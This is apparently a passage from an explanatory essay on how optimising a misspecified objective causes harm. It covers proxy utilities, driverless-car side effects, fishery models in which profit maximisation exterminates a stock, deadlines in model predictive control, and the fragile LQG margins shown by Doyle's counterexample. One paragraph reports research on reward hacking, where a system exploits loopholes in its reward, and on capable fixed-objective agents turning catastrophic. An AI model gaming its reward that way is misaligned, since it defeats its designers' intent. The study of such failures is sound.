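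Cross and colleagues studied proxies of that kind, which rise with every attribute but trade them off differently from the human. They proved that when the set of feasible states is bounded, optimising one of these proxies can reduce true utility to $\eta$ or below if and only if the Pareto frontier contains a state with utility that low. At a state on this frontier, no attribute can increase unless another decreases. In their example, an AI agent runs a restaurant on a fixed budget, and its objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Some proxies that increase with both are highest when the agent buys the cheapest ingredients and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

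In the three-goods example, the proxy's weights must be very wrong to do much harm. If the proxy gives the third good half its proper weight, the optimum is 4.8, 4.8 and 2.4 units, and true utility is 4.01, barely below the best value. With one hundredth of the proper weight, the third good gets 0.06 units and true utility falls to 0.76. Cross and colleagues stress that they proved only that harmful proxies exist. They did not estimate how likely a training process is to produce one. Whether wrong weights do harm also depends on the shape of the feasible region. Cross and colleagues describe "sturdy" regions, which they consider unnatural, where no proxy of this kind does even partial damage.

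### When an omission does no harm

In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell made a much stronger claim than "often". He grouped AI with control theory, which uses cost functions, and statistics, which uses loss functions, under one "standard model" in which people fix an objective and a machine optimises it. In his view, catastrophe is assured if the machine is highly competent and people cannot specify their preferences completely and correctly.

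Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an incomplete specification is not necessarily unsafe, because the danger depends on the task, the environment and the available actions. A numerical difference between the written objective and the human one does not prove a defect either. For example, doubling the objective and adding 7 changes its values but not the optimal policy. They instead check whether any policy that maximises the written objective is unacceptable to the people it affects.

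Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, describe a driverless car that fails this test. Its designers made sure it yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules, but its objective is to minimise travel time. Driving fast through puddles is therefore optimal, and the car splashes people on the pavement. They call this a negative side effect, an undesired effect that occurs in addition to the intended ones. Keeping pedestrians dry would require the car to slow down, and because the objective gives this no weight, the car would not accept a one-second delay to avoid splashing a whole queue at a bus stop.

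The harm is still modest, because driving through a puddle does little worse than soak a pedestrian. Saisubramanian and colleagues suspect that many side effects are like this, bad enough to need attention but not to take the cars off the road. If every route has puddles, the effect is unavoidable, and somebody has to decide how much delay to accept to keep pedestrians dry. They also describe a side effect with a different cause. Driverless cars in Boston, programmed not to run into obstacles, stopped for seagulls that stood in the street and would not move. The objective was correct, since users wanted the cars to avoid obstacles. The omission was in the cars' model, which did not include the fact that edging forward would startle the birds until developers added it.

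Where the omitted quantity does not compete with those in the objective, reducing it does not improve the objective's value. If the third good had its own supply of labour, dividing the remaining labour between the first two would not affect the third good's output. Optimisation may even improve an omitted quantity. The heater's cost function omits damp, but it includes warmth, which helps to keep the walls dry.

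An omission can also be harmless because the counted quantities saturate, meaning that beyond some amount, more of them adds nothing to the objective. Suppose the proxy gives no credit for more than 4 units of either counted good. It reaches its maximum once both have 4 units, and the optimiser gains nothing by using the 4 that remain. A regulator has this property by design, since heating a room past its target only makes the objective worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude saturation by requiring the proxy to keep rising with each counted attribute. How much is left for the third good depends on the limit, and with a limit of 5.9 units the optimiser could leave only 0.2.

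An objective that gives the car no reason to do harm may also give it no reason to avoid harm. If the car can choose between two equally fast roads, one dry and one full of puddles, both score the same on its objective. The objective is still defective by Sienicki and Sienicki's test, because one of the optimal policies soaks pedestrians, but which road the car takes depends on how its software breaks ties.

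Sienicki and Sienicki also prove a bound that covers omissions and other errors. If the written objective differs from the human evaluation by at most $\varepsilon$ for every available policy, the policy that maximises the written objective scores at most $2\varepsilon$ below the best available policy on the human evaluation. The policy that people would rate highest scores at most $\varepsilon$ lower on the written objective than on the human evaluation. The optimiser's chosen policy scores at least as well on the written objective, and its human evaluation is at most $\varepsilon$ below that score.

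Suppose a rule keeps each of the three goods at 1 unit or more. Adding 1.15 to the proxy does not change its optimum, and the adjusted proxy is then always within 1.15 of true utility. The guarantee limits the loss to 2.30, and the actual loss is 0.75. Without the rule, no value of $\varepsilon$ works, because the gap between the proxy and true utility grows without limit as the third good approaches zero. Testing ordinary divisions would give little warning, because the gap varies by only 0.51 as the third good ranges from 3 to 5 units but changes by 5.3 between 4 units and 0.02. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point more generally, that an error that looks small on tested examples may be much larger for the policies that optimisation reaches.

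Optimisation may also stop before it does damage. If the example starts at 2, 2 and 8 units, true utility is initially 3.47. As the proxy rises, true utility rises to 4.16 at 4 units each, then falls, returning to 3.47 when the third good is down to about 1.07 units. Stopping before that point leaves true utility higher than at the start, even though the objective was wrong throughout.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for AI agents with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. Marklund and colleagues note that most reported cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its reward, have been benign. They then give conditions under which almost any fixed objective of this kind becomes catastrophic if the agent is capable enough, although random behaviour would be safe. A robot with an untrained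 control network, for instance, falls over and lies there. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable results.

Choosing how much to optimise is difficult. *Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people optimise it, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which a proxy breaks down. In the three-goods example, the proxy rises from 1.39 through 2.77 to 3.58, with no kink where true utility peaks. A designer would need the true utility function to find that peak, and would not need the proxy if they could write that function down.

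## Can the optimal plan be to destroy the thing being managed?

In the earlier examples, the optimal plan harmed things that the objective omitted, such as the third good or keeping pedestrians dry. An optimal plan can also destroy the asset that produces the income being maximized, as the mathematician Colin Clark showed in *The economics of over-exploitation* (1973). Economists had concentrated on competition, where rivals can catch any fish that one boat spares. Clark argued that even a corporate owner with no rivals "might actually prefer extermination to conservation" (quoted in the University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish*, 2007).

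This contradicted a 1962 study of Pacific halibut by Crutchfield and Zellner. According to Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, the study concluded that a private sole owner would never push a stock below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch, however high the owner's discount rate.

### The harvesting rule

Let $x$ be the number of animals, $F(x)$ their natural growth per year and $h$ the yearly harvest, so that

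$$\frac{dx}{dt} = F(x) - h$$

The owner sells each animal at a constant price $p$ and, for now, catches it at no cost. With a discount rate $\delta$, the objective to maximise is

$$J = \int_0^\infty e^{-\delta t}\,p\,h\,dt$$

Replacing $h$ with $F(x) - dx/dt$ and integrating by parts gives

$$J = p x_0 + p\int_0^\infty e^{-\delta t}\,\big[F(x) - \delta x\big]\,dt$$

The first term is what the starting stock $x_0$ would fetch if the owner sold all of it today. The integral is the gain from keeping animals alive: their growth, less the interest that their sale price would have earned. If the boats can catch any number at short notice, the owner can pick the stock that makes the bracket largest and hold it there. At that stock

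$$F'(x) = \delta$$

so one more animal adds exactly as much growth as its price would earn in the bank.

A common choice for $F$ is logistic growth, $F(x) = rx(1 - x/K)$. Here $r$ is the growth rate when animals are few, and $K$ is now the capacity, the number that the habitat can support. Growth is fastest at half of capacity, which therefore gives the maximum sustainable yield. The rule becomes

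$$x^* = \frac{K}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\delta}{r}\right)$$

The table uses $r = 5\%$, a capacity of 100,000 whales and a starting stock of 50,000. The values are in units of the price of one whale.

| Discount rate | Optimal stock | Yearly catch from then on | Value of the optimal plan | Value of holding 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40,000 | 1,200 | 130,000 | 125,000 |
| 3% | 20,000 | 800 | 56,700 | 41,700 |
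| 5% | 0 | 0 | 50,000 | 25,000 |

At an interest rate of 5% or more, the bracket is negative for every positive stock, and the best plan is to sell everything. An owner who keeps 50,000 whales can take 1,250 a year indefinitely, but one who sells them all and banks the money at 5% earns the price of 2,500 whales a year. Boats can catch only so many whales at a time, so the owner can't sell them all at once. *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks* (Clark, Clarke and Munro, 1979) describes the best route to the optimal stock as the "most rapid" one, with maximum fishing above it and none below it. If the optimal stock is zero, the owner fishes at the maximum rate until no whales are left.

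Real whale populations grow at rates near the threshold. Those recovering from whaling give a rough measure of $r$, since they are mostly far below capacity. Blue whales off Iceland have increased by 4 to 5.2% a year and Antarctic blue whales by an estimated 7.3%, according to *Unreported catches, impact of whaling and current status of blue whales*. *Density-dependent changes in the distribution of Southern Right Whales* gives an average of 7.5% for southern right whales. North Atlantic right whales have increased by only about 2%, but *The recovery of North Atlantic right whales* projects growth of at least 4% at their best recorded survival rates and finds that people cause nearly all deaths after the calf stage. If catching whales cost nothing, an owner who could earn 10% elsewhere would exterminate all of these populations. An owner who could earn only 3% elsewhere would keep Antarctic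 blue whales at about 29% of capacity.

Whalers nearly exterminated that population. *Circumpolar Diversity and Geographic Differentiation of mtDNA* estimates that it fell from between 235,000 and 307,000 before modern whaling to below 400 in 1972. But many fleets hunted these whales, some of them illegally, so the collapse doesn't show what a sole owner would do. In *Saving the Whales*, Allen and Keay studied an earlier case, the Dutch hunt for the bowhead whale in the eastern Arctic, and found that policies with profit as their sole objective could have saved the whales and raised the whalers' incomes. In that case, at least, the harm arose because nobody was maximising the profit of the whole hunt.

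### Costs that rise as the stock thins

The derivation left out the cost of catching animals, which usually rises as they become scarce. Clark, Clarke and Munro assume that a day's fishing catches a fixed fraction of whatever is there. With half as many fish in the sea, each one costs twice as much to catch. If $c(x)$ is the cost per animal, repeating the derivation gives a modified rule:

$$F'(x) - \frac{c'(x)\,F(x)}{p - c(x)} = \delta$$

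Because $c$ falls as $x$ rises, $c'(x)$ is negative, so the second term increases the return on leaving an animal alive. The animal breeds and also makes the rest of the harvest cheaper. Suppose harvesting becomes unprofitable when the stock falls to 10% of capacity, and $r$ is still 5%.

| Discount rate | Optimal stock, free harvesting | Optimal stock, rising costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% of capacity | 47% |
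| 3% | 20% | 34% |
| 5% | 0 | 25% |
| 10% | 0 | 16% |
| 20% | 0 | 13% |

However impatient the owner, the stock never falls below 10%, because every catch beyond that point loses money.

Extinction therefore requires that the discount rate exceed $r$ and that even the last animal be worth catching. Munro and Sumaila add that Clark's more rigorous condition was a discount rate above $2r$. The factor of two comes from the cost effect. In the borderline case where catching the last animal just breaks even and the profit per animal rises in proportion to the stock, the left side of the modified rule is $r(2 - 3x/K)$, so a positive stock can satisfy the rule at any discount rate below $2r$.

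In *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, Sinn (1982) used the same effect to criticize a 1977 model by the economist Vernon Smith, in which any sufficiently slow-growing species went extinct. Smith assumed, as economists usually do for factories, that doubling both the workers and the fish would double the catch, and that for a given stock, each extra worker would catch less than the one before. A small enough crew could then make a profit however few fish remained. Sinn objected that the ocean doesn't double along with the fish, so doubling the fish also doubles their density and makes them easier to find. If the catch per worker depends only on density, Smith's model always preserves some stock.

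Sinn did not think this settled the matter. Fish that gather in dense schools, such as the Peruvian anchovy, may remain easy to catch until none are left. Costs may also fail to protect a species that boats meet while hunting another. *Unreported catches, impact of whaling and current status of blue whales* reports that most blue whale sightings off north-western Spain are of lone animals or mixed schools with fin whales. A whaler hunting fin whales could take a blue whale at little extra cost, even if a trip for blue whales alone would lose money.

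### Small stocks and minimum populations

A species may also die out below some minimum population, perhaps because mates no longer find each other. Sinn suggested that extinction might then be optimal even though animals cost more to catch as they become scarce. Cropper (1988) proved this in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* for any starting stock close enough to that minimum, provided that catching animals is still profitable below it. The proof holds even at a low discount rate and if the cost of catching the last animal is infinite.

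A stock just above the minimum it needs to survive recovers too slowly to be worth waiting for. Suppose a species needs 1,000 animals to survive, and its surplus over 1,000 grows by at most 5% a year. A stock of 1,010 then needs at least 92 years to reach 2,000. At a 3% discount rate, income that far in the future is worth about 6% of its face value today, while the owner can sell the 1,010 animals now. Earlier overfishing by competing boats can leave a stock in this position, and Cropper warns that a profit-maximising manager who inherits it may wipe it out.

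Cropper's other result is for species with no minimum population. If extra harvest brings diminishing benefits and the discount rate exceeds the species' growth potential, extinction is optimal for small enough starting stocks, but a large stock may still be safe. *On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return* (Olson and Roy, 1996) gives an example in which an extra unit of stock never yields more than 1.37 units in the next period. At a discount rate of 45%, the optimal plan eliminates small stocks but conserves large ones, because they make harvesting more rewarding. At 47%, it eliminates large stocks too and conserves only those in between, so a manager can't assume that a plentiful species is safe.

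### The dispute over real fisheries

Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn (2007), in *Economics of overexploitation revisited*, estimated the most profitable stock size for four fisheries: two tunas of the western and central Pacific, and the northern tiger prawn and orange roughy of Australia. In every case it was larger than the stock that gives the maximum sustainable yield, even for the long-lived, slow-growing orange roughy. Once stocks reached this size, the same or a slightly smaller catch would take 20 to 30% less fishing effort, according to the University of Washington, where Hilborn worked. Grafton and colleagues also found that profits turn negative long before the fish run out.

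Under the modified rule, high fishing costs can keep the optimal stock large even when the discount rate is high. For example, with logistic growth and a discount rate equal to $r$, the optimal stock exceeds half of capacity if the stock level at which fishing stops being profitable is above a third of capacity.

Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010) replied in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources* that the fear of extinction was "regrettably, not baseless". In a comment under the same title, Kompas, Hilborn and Grafton (2010) answered that one cannot presume extinction is the owner's best strategy, because the most profitable stock may exceed the maximum-yield stock even when the stock grows very slowly and the discount rate is much higher than the growth rate.

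By then the disagreement had narrowed to two exponents. Suppose that effort $E$ on a stock $x$ gives a catch of

$$h = qE^{\alpha}x^{\beta}$$

where $q$ is a constant. If boats take a fixed fraction of the stock each year, the cost per fish varies as $x^{(1-\alpha-\beta)/\alpha}$. It rises without limit as the stock disappears if $\alpha+\beta$ is greater than 1, and it doesn't rise at all if the sum is 1 or less. Clark proved that extinction is never optimal in the first case, whatever the discount rate. In the other, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes it optimal. Munro and Sumaila, who had been Clark's co-authors in the exchange, point out that for one of the four fisheries, his opponents' own estimates add up to exactly 1. That is the factory assumption that Sinn had found implausible for fish.

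An estimate exactly on the boundary is weak evidence either way, especially as nobody has observed catches near a stock of zero. On the practical question, Grafton and colleagues have the better evidence, since extinction was not the profitable choice in any of their fisheries at current prices and costs. But they accepted in 2007 that maximising profit could in theory deplete a stock, and their evidence from four fisheries cannot rule this out elsewhere.

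### Whose intent does extinction violate?

If the owner in Clark's model wants only money and discounts future money at the market rate, the objective matches the owner's intent, so the extinction is not a perverse instantiation. It is still a loss to people who had no say in the objective, such as those who want whales to exist.

The answer changes if a government grants one company permanent rights to a fish stock because it expects a sole owner to look after the fish, as the halibut study had predicted. The company's profit is then a proxy for conservation. If the company sells off the whole stock, it defeats the purpose of the grant, even though it has kept to the terms. Clark, Munro and Sumaila concluded that there are definite limits to how far privatising fisheries is good for society.

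Public ownership would not help if the public manager maximised the same formula. Munro and Sumaila give two reasons to expect a different formula. Society's discount rate is probably lower than a private owner's, and people place a value on a species' existence that private owners have little reason to count. If each living animal is worth $v$ a year to the public, the rule for free harvesting becomes

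$$F'(x) + \frac{v}{p} = \delta$$

When $r$ and $\delta$ are both 5%, setting $v$ to 2% of the market price raises the optimal stock from zero to 20% of capacity.

The discount rate is also open to argument. Ekeland and Sumaila, in *Sustainable fisheries management*, conclude that fairness between generations should lower it from $\delta$ to $\delta - n$, where $n$ is the rate at which the population renews itself. If $n$ were 2% a year, an owner who used 5% would have to use 3%, which again puts the stock at 20% of capacity. Strulik (2017) replaces the constant rate with one that may start high but declines over time. In that model extinction is impossible, and the stock always settles at the maximum-yield level or, if people also value the environment directly, at the best sustainable level. The standard formula's constant discount rate is therefore a substantive choice, though it can look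 like a technical convenience.

### Plans with a deadline

A patient owner can make the same mistake if the plan has a final date. Suppose that the objective counts revenue only until time $T$. The integration by parts then leaves an extra term:

$$J = p x_0 - p e^{-\delta T}x(T) + p\int_0^T e^{-\delta t}\,\big[F(x) - \delta x\big]\,dt$$

Every animal still alive at $T$ reduces the total. With a discount rate of zero and a 30-year plan, the owner of the 50,000 whales takes 1,250 a year, as a conservationist might recommend, then sells all 50,000 on the last day.

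*Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020) solves a more realistic fishery model, with fishing costs and a maximum fishing rate. For most of the plan, the fish density stays at 2.75, compared with a highest sustainable density of 5. Then the fishing rate jumps from 2.25 to its maximum of 5, and the density falls to roughly 1.7 in about the last 0.23 time units. Some fish remain because fishing stops being profitable at a density of 1 and the boats can't work any faster. The long middle stretch is called the "turnpike" because optimal plans for different horizons and starting stocks differ mainly in how they join and leave it, much as drivers on long journeys use the same motorway. A longer horizon therefore delays the final run-down but does not remove it.

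This matters for model predictive control, in which the controller plans some hours or days ahead (the horizon), carries out only the first action, measures the plant again and makes a new plan that ends one step later. If the horizon is long enough, the controller always replans before it reaches the final run-down, but if the horizon is short, the first action may already be part of the run-down, and the controller then empties the stock.

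### Terminal costs and constraints

Adding a terminal cost can prevent this, as with the heated room. If each surviving whale is valued at $s$ at time $T$, the extra term becomes $-(p-s)e^{-\delta T}x(T)$. When $s$ is 90% of the market price, the plan still sells every whale on the last day. When $s$ equals the full price, a last-minute sale gains nothing, so the owner holds the optimal stock to the end. In general, the right terminal value is whatever the remaining stock would earn under optimal management from then on. Computing it exactly means solving the long-horizon problem the designer wanted to avoid, so designers approximate it. In *Mathematical model for sustainable fisheries resource management accounting for size spectrum* (2026), the objective for one fishing season includes a term for the fish left at the end, just before they spawn.

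The alternative is a terminal constraint, which requires every plan to end in an acceptable state. Batteries are a typical use, because a controller that minimises today's electricity bill has no reason to leave charge for tomorrow. *Economic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Microgrids* (Gutekunst, Nurkanovic and colleagues, 2026) simulates a small power network with generators and batteries, and uses a terminal constraint on the charge to stop the controller from emptying the batteries completely. The paper also shows that such a constraint may not be enough. If a generator must run for a minimum time once started, a plan can meet the constraint today and leave the controller with no permissible plan at the next step. Further constraints were needed, built from a repeating schedule computed in advance.

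A terminal condition can greatly shorten the planning horizon a controller needs. In one test week in *Grid-Compatible Flexibility from Multi-Energy Systems via Cyclic-Terminal Economic MPC* (2026), a battery controller needed a horizon of two days for the charge to fully follow the long-run optimal pattern without a terminal condition, but only 20 minutes with one.

The designer still has to choose a sensible end state. Engineers often choose the best steady state, but a battery held at a constant charge cannot store electricity when it is cheap for use when it is expensive. *Economic Model Predictive Control with Policy-Guided Terminal Ingredients* (2026) therefore takes the end state for a two-battery system from a simple rule-based policy instead.

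A rolling deadline also weakens the constraint. In the whale example, suppose $r$ and $\delta$ are both 5% and every 20-year plan must end with the stock at 40% of capacity. The best plan is to cut the stock at once to about 20%, the lowest level from which it can recover in time, and then ban whaling for 20 years. But a year later the owner makes a new 20-year plan, which moves the deadline back a year and allows the owner to harvest the year's growth. If this happens every year, the stock stays near 20% forever, although every plan ends at 40%.

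Fixing the deadline to the calendar prevents this, but then the controller has to meet it. *Economic MPC with an Online Reference Trajectory for Battery Scheduling* (2024) examines a rule that the battery be at least half full at the end of each planning period, which keeps capacity for the next day. In one comparison, the battery had little charge left at 21:00 and the controller still had to meet this minimum. Peak demand on the grid reached 238 kW, against 221 kW under a more conventional controller, which means a higher bill for customers whose tariffs include peak demand.

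Engineers who compare controllers also need to account for the value of the end state. *Efficient MPC-Based Energy Management System for Secure and Cost-Effective Microgrid Operations* (2025) tested horizons of 6, 12 and 24 hours on a network with batteries. With the shorter horizons, the controller had trouble reaching the required charge by the end of the day, so the study added the cost of the missing energy to the operating cost. With that cost included, the 24-hour horizon was the cheapest. Without the correction, a controller that drained the battery would have looked cheaper than it was.

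## Why can an optimal controller fail on the real plant?

The plan to sell every whale on the last day works as its model predicts. Optimal controllers can also do harm because the real plant differs from the model, and some tolerate almost no difference. Engineers measure this tolerance with stability margins, the amounts by which a feedback loop can change before the controlled plant becomes unstable.

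The gain margin is the range over which the actuator's strength can vary without making the plant unstable. For example, the one-state plant $dx/dt = x + u$ might have the optimal controller $u = -3x$ and an actuator that delivers $m$ times the commanded action. The deviation then follows $dx/dt = (1 - 3m)x$, so it decays to zero whenever $m$ is above one third. The plant stays stable even if the actuator loses nearly two-thirds of its strength or is far too strong.

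The phase margin is the smallest extra lag that makes the loop unstable. If the controller responds late to an oscillating deviation, its response may add to the swing instead of opposing it. Engineers express the lag as an angle, with 360° for a full cycle. In the example, the phase margin is about 71°.

The delay margin is the same limit expressed as a time. The critical oscillation advances by 2.83 radians per time unit, so a lag of 71° (1.23 radians) corresponds to a delay of 0.44 time units in the sensor, computer or actuator.

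### What the LQR guarantees

An LQR has generous gain and phase margins whatever weights the designer chooses. For a single-input plant, this follows from Kalman's condition that the return difference $|1 + L(i\omega)|$ is at least 1 at every frequency.

A loop is on the edge of instability when a signal returns unchanged after one trip around it, which means $L(i\omega) = -1$ at some frequency. If the actuator multiplies every action by $m$, this happens when $L(i\omega) = -1/m$ instead. Kalman's condition keeps $L$ at least a distance of 1 from $-1$. *Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR* shows this as a circle of radius 1 around $-1$ that $L$ never enters. $L$ therefore never takes a real value between $-2$ and 0. Since $-1/m$ lies in that range for every $m$ above one half, the loop stays stable if the gain falls by up to half or rises without limit.

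An extra lag rotates $L$ without changing its size, so it can bring $L$ to $-1$ only from a point where $|L| = 1$. Because $L$ stays at least 1 away from $-1$, any such point is at least 60° from $-1$ around the unit circle. The loop therefore tolerates any lag of less than 60°. In the one-state plant, a gain of 2 meets both limits exactly.

According to Safonov and Fan, P. K. Wong proved the gain-margin result in a 1975 master's thesis under Athans, including the case where the gains of several actuators change at once. Safonov and Athans added the 60° phase margin a year later.

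The guarantee does not cover delay. Raising the one-state controller's gain from 3 to 100 increases its phase margin from 71° to 89° but cuts its delay margin from 0.44 to 0.016 time units, because the critical oscillation becomes much faster. The guarantee also does not cover individual sensors, so the optimal controller for the three tanks could satisfy it and still make them unstable when one sensor failed.

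### Doyle's counterexample

The guarantee also assumes that the controller measures every state. An LQG controller works from estimates, and John Doyle showed in 1978 that it has no guaranteed margins. MacMillan and McCuller (2026) quote his paper's entire abstract, "There are none", in *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*.

Doyle's plant has two states, of which the controller measures only the first:

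$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = x_2 + u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v$$

Here $w$ is a random disturbance of intensity $\sigma$ that strikes both states at once, and $v$ is measurement noise of intensity 1. The cost is the long-run average of $q(x_1 + x_2)^2 + u^2$. The optimal controller is

$$u = -f(\hat x_1 + \hat x_2), \qquad f = 2 + \sqrt{4 + q}$$

where $\hat x_1$ and $\hat x_2$ are estimates of the states. The optimal estimator runs a copy of the plant and corrects both estimates by the same multiple of its prediction error:

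$$\frac{d\hat x_1}{dt} = \hat x_1 + \hat x_2 + d(y - \hat x_1), \qquad \frac{d\hat x_2}{dt} = \hat x_2 + u + d(y - \hat x_1), \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4 + \sigma}$$

Now let the actuator deliver $mu$ to the plant while the estimator's copy still receives $u$. The motion of plant and estimator together depends on the roots of

$$s^4 + (d+f-4)s^3 + (df-2d-2f+6)s^2 + \big[d+f-4+2(m-1)df\big]s + \big[1-(m-1)df\big]$$

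For the motion to die out, every coefficient must be positive. Only the last two contain $m$, and they require

$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{df}, \qquad m > 1 - \frac{d+f-4}{2df}$$

With $q = \sigma = 1$, both $f$ and $d$ are about 4.24. The first condition fails if the actuator is about 5.6% too strong, and the second puts the lower limit at about 0.875. However, positive coefficients are necessary for stability but not sufficient. The full test for a polynomial of this degree also requires a condition that combines the coefficients, which raises the lower limit to 0.92.

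An actuator 10% stronger than the model assumes would therefore make this plant unstable, and the deviation would eventually double about every 7.6 time units. If the controller could measure both states, the same plant with the same cost function would stay stable for every $m$ above 0.47.

Larger weights shrink the stability margin because $f$ grows with $q$ and $d$ grows with $\sigma$. With $q = 1$ and $\sigma = 10^{12}$, an actuator that is too strong by about two parts in ten million destabilises the loop. Doyle pointed out that designers had often treated a low penalty on action, or a high assumed disturbance, as a way to make a loop less sensitive. He advised checking the margins of each LQG design.

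Doyle's example shows that there is no single level of model error that every LQG controller can tolerate. It does not show that every LQG controller is fragile, and *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) calculates how much model error a given LQG design can tolerate.

### Skogestad's letter

Much later, the chemical engineer Sigurd Skogestad wrote to Doyle to ask what had become of the problem. LQG, repackaged as model predictive control, seemed to be in use almost everywhere, yet engineers rarely mentioned small margins. Skogestad wondered whether poor robustness was rare when engineers chose reasonable weights, so he calculated the margins of several controllers on Doyle's plant.

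| Controller | Lowest stable gain | Highest stable gain | Phase margin | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doyle's LQG, $q = \sigma = 1$ | 0.92 | 1.06 | 9.0° | 0.132 |
| Doyle's LQG, $q = 1$, $\sigma = 10^{12}$ | 0.904 | 1.0000002 | 18.4° | 0.252 |
| LQR, $q = 1$ | 0.47 | no limit | 61.8° | 0.270 |
| LQR, $q = 1{,}000$ | 0.059 | no limit | 86.6° | 0.045 |
| PID | 0.33 | no limit | 46.1° | 0.077 |

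He found that no choice of weights makes Doyle's design robust enough. Neither $f$ nor $d$ can be less than 4, so $df$ is at least 16 and the loop can tolerate a rise in gain of at most 6.25%. The other condition limits the tolerable fall to at most 12.5%. Skogestad considered both margins unacceptable in practice.

The LQR rows show that the guarantee does not keep the delay margin from shrinking. As $q$ rises from 1 to 1,000, the gain and phase margins improve, but the delay margin falls to a sixth of its initial value. At $q = 10^6$ it is 0.0016 time units, and the delay from real sensors and computers might well exceed that.

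The PID controller is a standard feedback law that adds three terms, proportional to the deviation, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Skogestad tuned one with his own routine rule and was surprised by how well it did. It tolerates far larger gain errors than Doyle's LQG controller, but its delay margin is shorter, so it would be the worse choice for a plant whose main uncertainty is an unmodelled delay.

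Skogestad also used the counterexample to answer reviewers who told him that model predictive control, unlike his simpler schemes, came with a proof of stability. He replied that most such proofs assume perfect measurement of every state. Adding an estimator can leave the loop with arbitrarily poor margins.

### Fragile designs outside the counterexample

Doyle's plant is artificial, and its disturbance is unusual because it affects both states equally. But real design studies had already run into trouble. Besides the Trident submarine that surfaced in simulation, Safonov and Fan also describe a study of LQG control for the F-8C Crusader aircraft that had disappointing results. Its conclusion cited "the need for using common sense pragmatic techniques" to modify designs based on pure theory.

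A current example is LIGO, the observatory that detects gravitational waves. Its mirrors need constant realignment, but the controllers that align them also inject noise into the measurement. MacMillan and McCuller computed LQG controllers for one of these alignment loops, trading the mirror's total motion against the distance at which LIGO can detect merging neutron stars. All the controllers had phase margins below 10°, whereas engineers usually want at least 30°. MacMillan and McCuller judged these margins unacceptable because the interferometer's operating conditions drift.

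Skill in choosing weights helps, but perhaps less than it seems. *You are not fair with LQG!*, a note for readers of a control textbook, responds to Carl-Fredrik Lindberg, who had retuned a poorly performing LQG example from the book and obtained a good response. The note originally agreed with him and added that a good engineer can probably make any method work on a plant with one input and one output. A 2005 correction withdrew part of this. Lindberg had improved the response to changes in the target, but the feedback part of his controller was identical to the original, so its robustness was still poor.

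Learning a controller from trials does not avoid the problem either. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) tried 100,000 random controllers on a discrete-time version of Doyle's plant. The best one came within 8% of the LQG optimum, but it was nearly as fragile as the LQG controller, becoming unstable if the gain rose by 0.6% or fell by 3.7%. The search did not use a model to design the controller, but it scored every candidate at the same actuator gain.

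### Can a controller be too sensitive to its own coefficients?

*Robust, fragile, or optimal?* (Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1997) shifted the concern from errors in the plant to errors in the controller. Any physical controller implements its coefficients with limited precision. Keel and Bhattacharyya calculated that vanishingly small changes in those coefficients would destabilise the optimal and supposedly robust designs they presented. They added that such fragility usually appears as extremely poor gain and phase margins.

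In *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Mäkilä, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998), Mäkilä objected that the problem was already well known, that the examples were poor, and that a designer could remove the fragility by changing either the optimisation criterion or the way the controller is implemented. Keel and Bhattacharyya replied in the same paper, disagreeing with all three points.

*Fragility problem revisited* (Moreira and Basilio, 2007) checked Keel and Bhattacharyya's figures for how much a controller's coefficients can change before the system becomes unstable. Keel and Bhattacharyya had treated the coefficients as a vector, found the shortest change that causes instability, and divided its length by the length of the whole vector. For a magnetic suspension this gave a tolerance of about $1.5 \times 10^{-13}$%. But the sizes of that controller's varying coefficients range from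 about 1,500 to $8 \times 10^{17}$. The change cut one of the small coefficients by 80%, and it looked tiny only because the largest coefficients dominate the vector's length. When Moreira and Basilio let every coefficient vary independently by up to the same percentage, the controller tolerated 6.58%.

One example remained fragile under the better measure. Its designer had maximised only the upper gain margin, aiming for a loop that could tolerate a 3.5-fold rise in gain. Mäkilä had found an error in the published controller, but even the corrected version tolerated coefficient changes of only 0.14%, and a 0.35% fall in gain made the loop unstable.

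Moreira and Basilio blamed the criterion because, on this plant, adjusting the loop to tolerate a larger rise in gain makes it less tolerant of a fall. They replaced it with a criterion that rewards gain and phase tolerance together. The new controller stays stable for gains between 0.75 and 1.50 and tolerates changes of 14.2% in its coefficients.

These replies refute the most alarming figures and the idea that optimisation by itself makes a controller fragile. Even according to these replies, though, an optimal controller can be extremely fragile if its criterion leaves out one kind of tolerance, and engineers using quadratic costs had been leaving tolerance out since the 1960s.

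### Trading optimality for robustness

The standard repair for LQG relies on the similarity between an actuator error and an outside disturbance. In Doyle's plant, an actuator that delivers $mu$ instead of $u$ adds an unexpected $(m-1)u$ to the second state, much as a disturbance would. But the estimator is designed for a disturbance that always acts equally on both states, so increasing $\sigma$ does not make the estimator account for this error.

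Loop transfer recovery (LTR) designs the estimator for a fictitious disturbance that enters where the actuator does. As the designer increases the disturbance's intensity, the estimator relies more on the measurement and less on its own prediction, and the loop's behaviour approaches that of the LQR. Skogestad tried this on Doyle's plant. With a fictitious intensity of $10^{12}$ on the second state alone, the loop stayed stable for gains between 0.474 and 167.

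The repair raises the cost on the original model, by an amount that can be calculated exactly for Doyle's example with $q = \sigma = 1$. The costs below are for each controller running on that model, with the original disturbance and an accurate actuator.

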